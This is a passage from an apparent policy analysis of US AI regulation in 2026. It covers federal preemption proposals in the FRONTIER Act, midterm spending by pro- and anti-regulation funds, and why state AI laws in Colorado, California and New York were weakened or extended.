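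The clause in the FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23, was narrower. It barred only "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Because it barred new obligations, it would have directly obstructed later stages. For example, a state could not have added audits to a disclosure law, the most common way of tightening one. Two of California's November proposals, compulsory verification and wider incident reporting, fall within the three areas. The state's proposed shutdown power might have been allowed, depending on how a court read the clause.

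Trahan published a revised outline on November 19 that would replace this ceiling with a floor, expand incident reporting, and require audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December, and Trahan might go ahead without him, according to Lau and colleagues.

Under a federal floor, courts would have to decide whether a state's law is stricter than the federal one, which may not be obvious. For example, federal law might require a yearly audit of a developer's safety plan, while a state requires a more thorough audit every two years. The full text, which Trahan has yet to release, may specify how to compare them.

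Trahan's proposal came 16 days after the midterm elections, which gave her party control of the House. The election is unlikely to be her only reason for proposing it, because she had faced criticism over preemption since before the June draft, including an advertising campaign in her home state. On November 22 the bipartisan National Governors Association also asked Congress to preserve states' authority over how AI is used in areas they already oversee (PYMNTS, *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*).

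### Campaign money on both sides

Two networks of political funds spent heavily on AI policy in the 2026 elections, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Backers include | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei |
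| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores' primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

Bores, the RAISE Act's co-sponsor, ran for Congress in New York City and lost the Democratic primary in June. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $50.7 million in spending by the two networks across all the primaries, including $21.3 million (about 42%) on Bores's race. Sledge's figure for Bores, which comes from federal records, is slightly lower than the $23 million implied by the table.

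The defeat could have discouraged other legislators from sponsoring AI laws. Callander had pointed to the cryptocurrency industry as an example of how such spending can work. But Leading the Future's success also provoked a backlash. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman withdrew a planned donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. By late October only 5 per cent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and Sledge's sources thought the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become.

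The networks' success rates are a poor measure of their influence. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won without it, and some candidates it backed do not share its views. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who later supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mostly to Republicans. Some of this money probably overlaps with Leading the Future's funds, and such donors have interests besides AI. Meta put $65 million into two funds aimed mainly at state politics in California.

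### What the November election reopened

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for Republicans, and a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. The new House will include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, a sponsor of Colorado's 2024 act, which the state legislature replaced six months before the election.

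New federal duties are still difficult to pass. Democrats have 56 senators and need at least four Republicans to reach 60 votes. Trump could then veto the bill. If every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even a united Democratic party would be up to 31 votes short in the House and 11 short in the Senate. At a panel in December, Fiefia and the head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center both doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year.

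The election did more to protect state laws. A Democratic House majority can block a federal limit on state rules without support from Republicans or the president. Stopping states from adding duties is hard for Congress for the same reasons that adding federal duties is.

Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more states. Stricter AI laws might therefore pass in more states, but party control is a poor predictor of whether they will. Democrats held the governorship and the legislature in Colorado, California and New York when those states weakened their AI laws.

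### Opposition that formed before anyone had complied

In Fernandez and Rodrik's model, people turn against a reform after living with it. The American cases mostly went differently.

| Law or order | What happened to the stricter duties | Had the first duties started? |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 act | Postponed, then weakened | No |
| California, audits in SB 53 | Removed before passage | No |
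| New York, RAISE Act | Weakened and postponed | No |
| Federal order of 2023 | First stage revoked, quarterly reports never adopted | Yes |
| California, since January 2026 | Auditor standards added, compulsory verification proposed | Yes |

In the three cases where state politicians weakened a law, companies and public bodies opposed it because of what they forecast it would cost them. The model does not require opposition to form this early. Martinelli and Tommasi's account of vetoes fits these cases better than a count of winners and losers does, and in each state the governor held the veto. Polis demanded changes from the day he signed. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 showed California's legislators how strict a bill he would refuse, and Hochul made her signature depend on an amendment. The governor therefore belongs near the top of any list of groups and institutions that could block a state's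 next stage.

A law also seems vulnerable between its signing and its start date. Colorado's law was scheduled to take effect more than 20 months after it was signed, and opponents used that time to reopen it. SB 53 took effect about three months after Newsom signed it, which left little time to do the same. The second phase of the acid rain programme survived a much longer wait, but by then power companies were already trading permits and had learned that compliance was cheap. A long delay is probably riskiest when it produces no experience that could prove opponents' forecasts wrong.

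California is the only state discussed here where developers have been complying with a first stage, SB 53, and its governor, Gavin Newsom, went on to propose further rules. This is only one case, and the security incidents of 2026 probably influenced Newsom more than eight months of safety plans did. Still, no visible movement to repeal SB 53 has emerged.

### How one state can supply another's next stage

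California's legislators dropped mandatory audits in 2025, but Illinois enacted them in 2026, over opposition from those who had defeated them in California. The largest developers do business in both states, so the effect on them will be much the same as if California had added audits in a second stage.

This works for duties on developers, since a handful of companies sell the same models everywhere, but much less well for rules on the use of AI. California's SB 947, which Newsom signed over the objections of the state's chamber of commerce, stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to dismiss people, but it doesn't protect an employee in Denver. When Colorado dropped its duty to prevent discrimination, only Colorado or Congress could restore it for people there.

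States can also copy one another's concessions. New York's weaker reporting rule copied only 12 lines of California's text. If California follows its experts' advice to widen incident reporting, Gounardes will have a stronger argument for doing the same in New York, because Hochul's preference for matching California would favour the stricter rule.

As state duties accumulate, large developers have more reason to accept federal duties in exchange for a single set of rules. When OpenAI backed California's auditing acts, it also called for mandatory national safety requirements. Trahan's floor would weaken the incentive to accept federal duties, because developers would still face stricter state laws. A floor protects later stages in the states but makes it harder to win the Republican votes that a federal stage would need, and a ceiling does the reverse.
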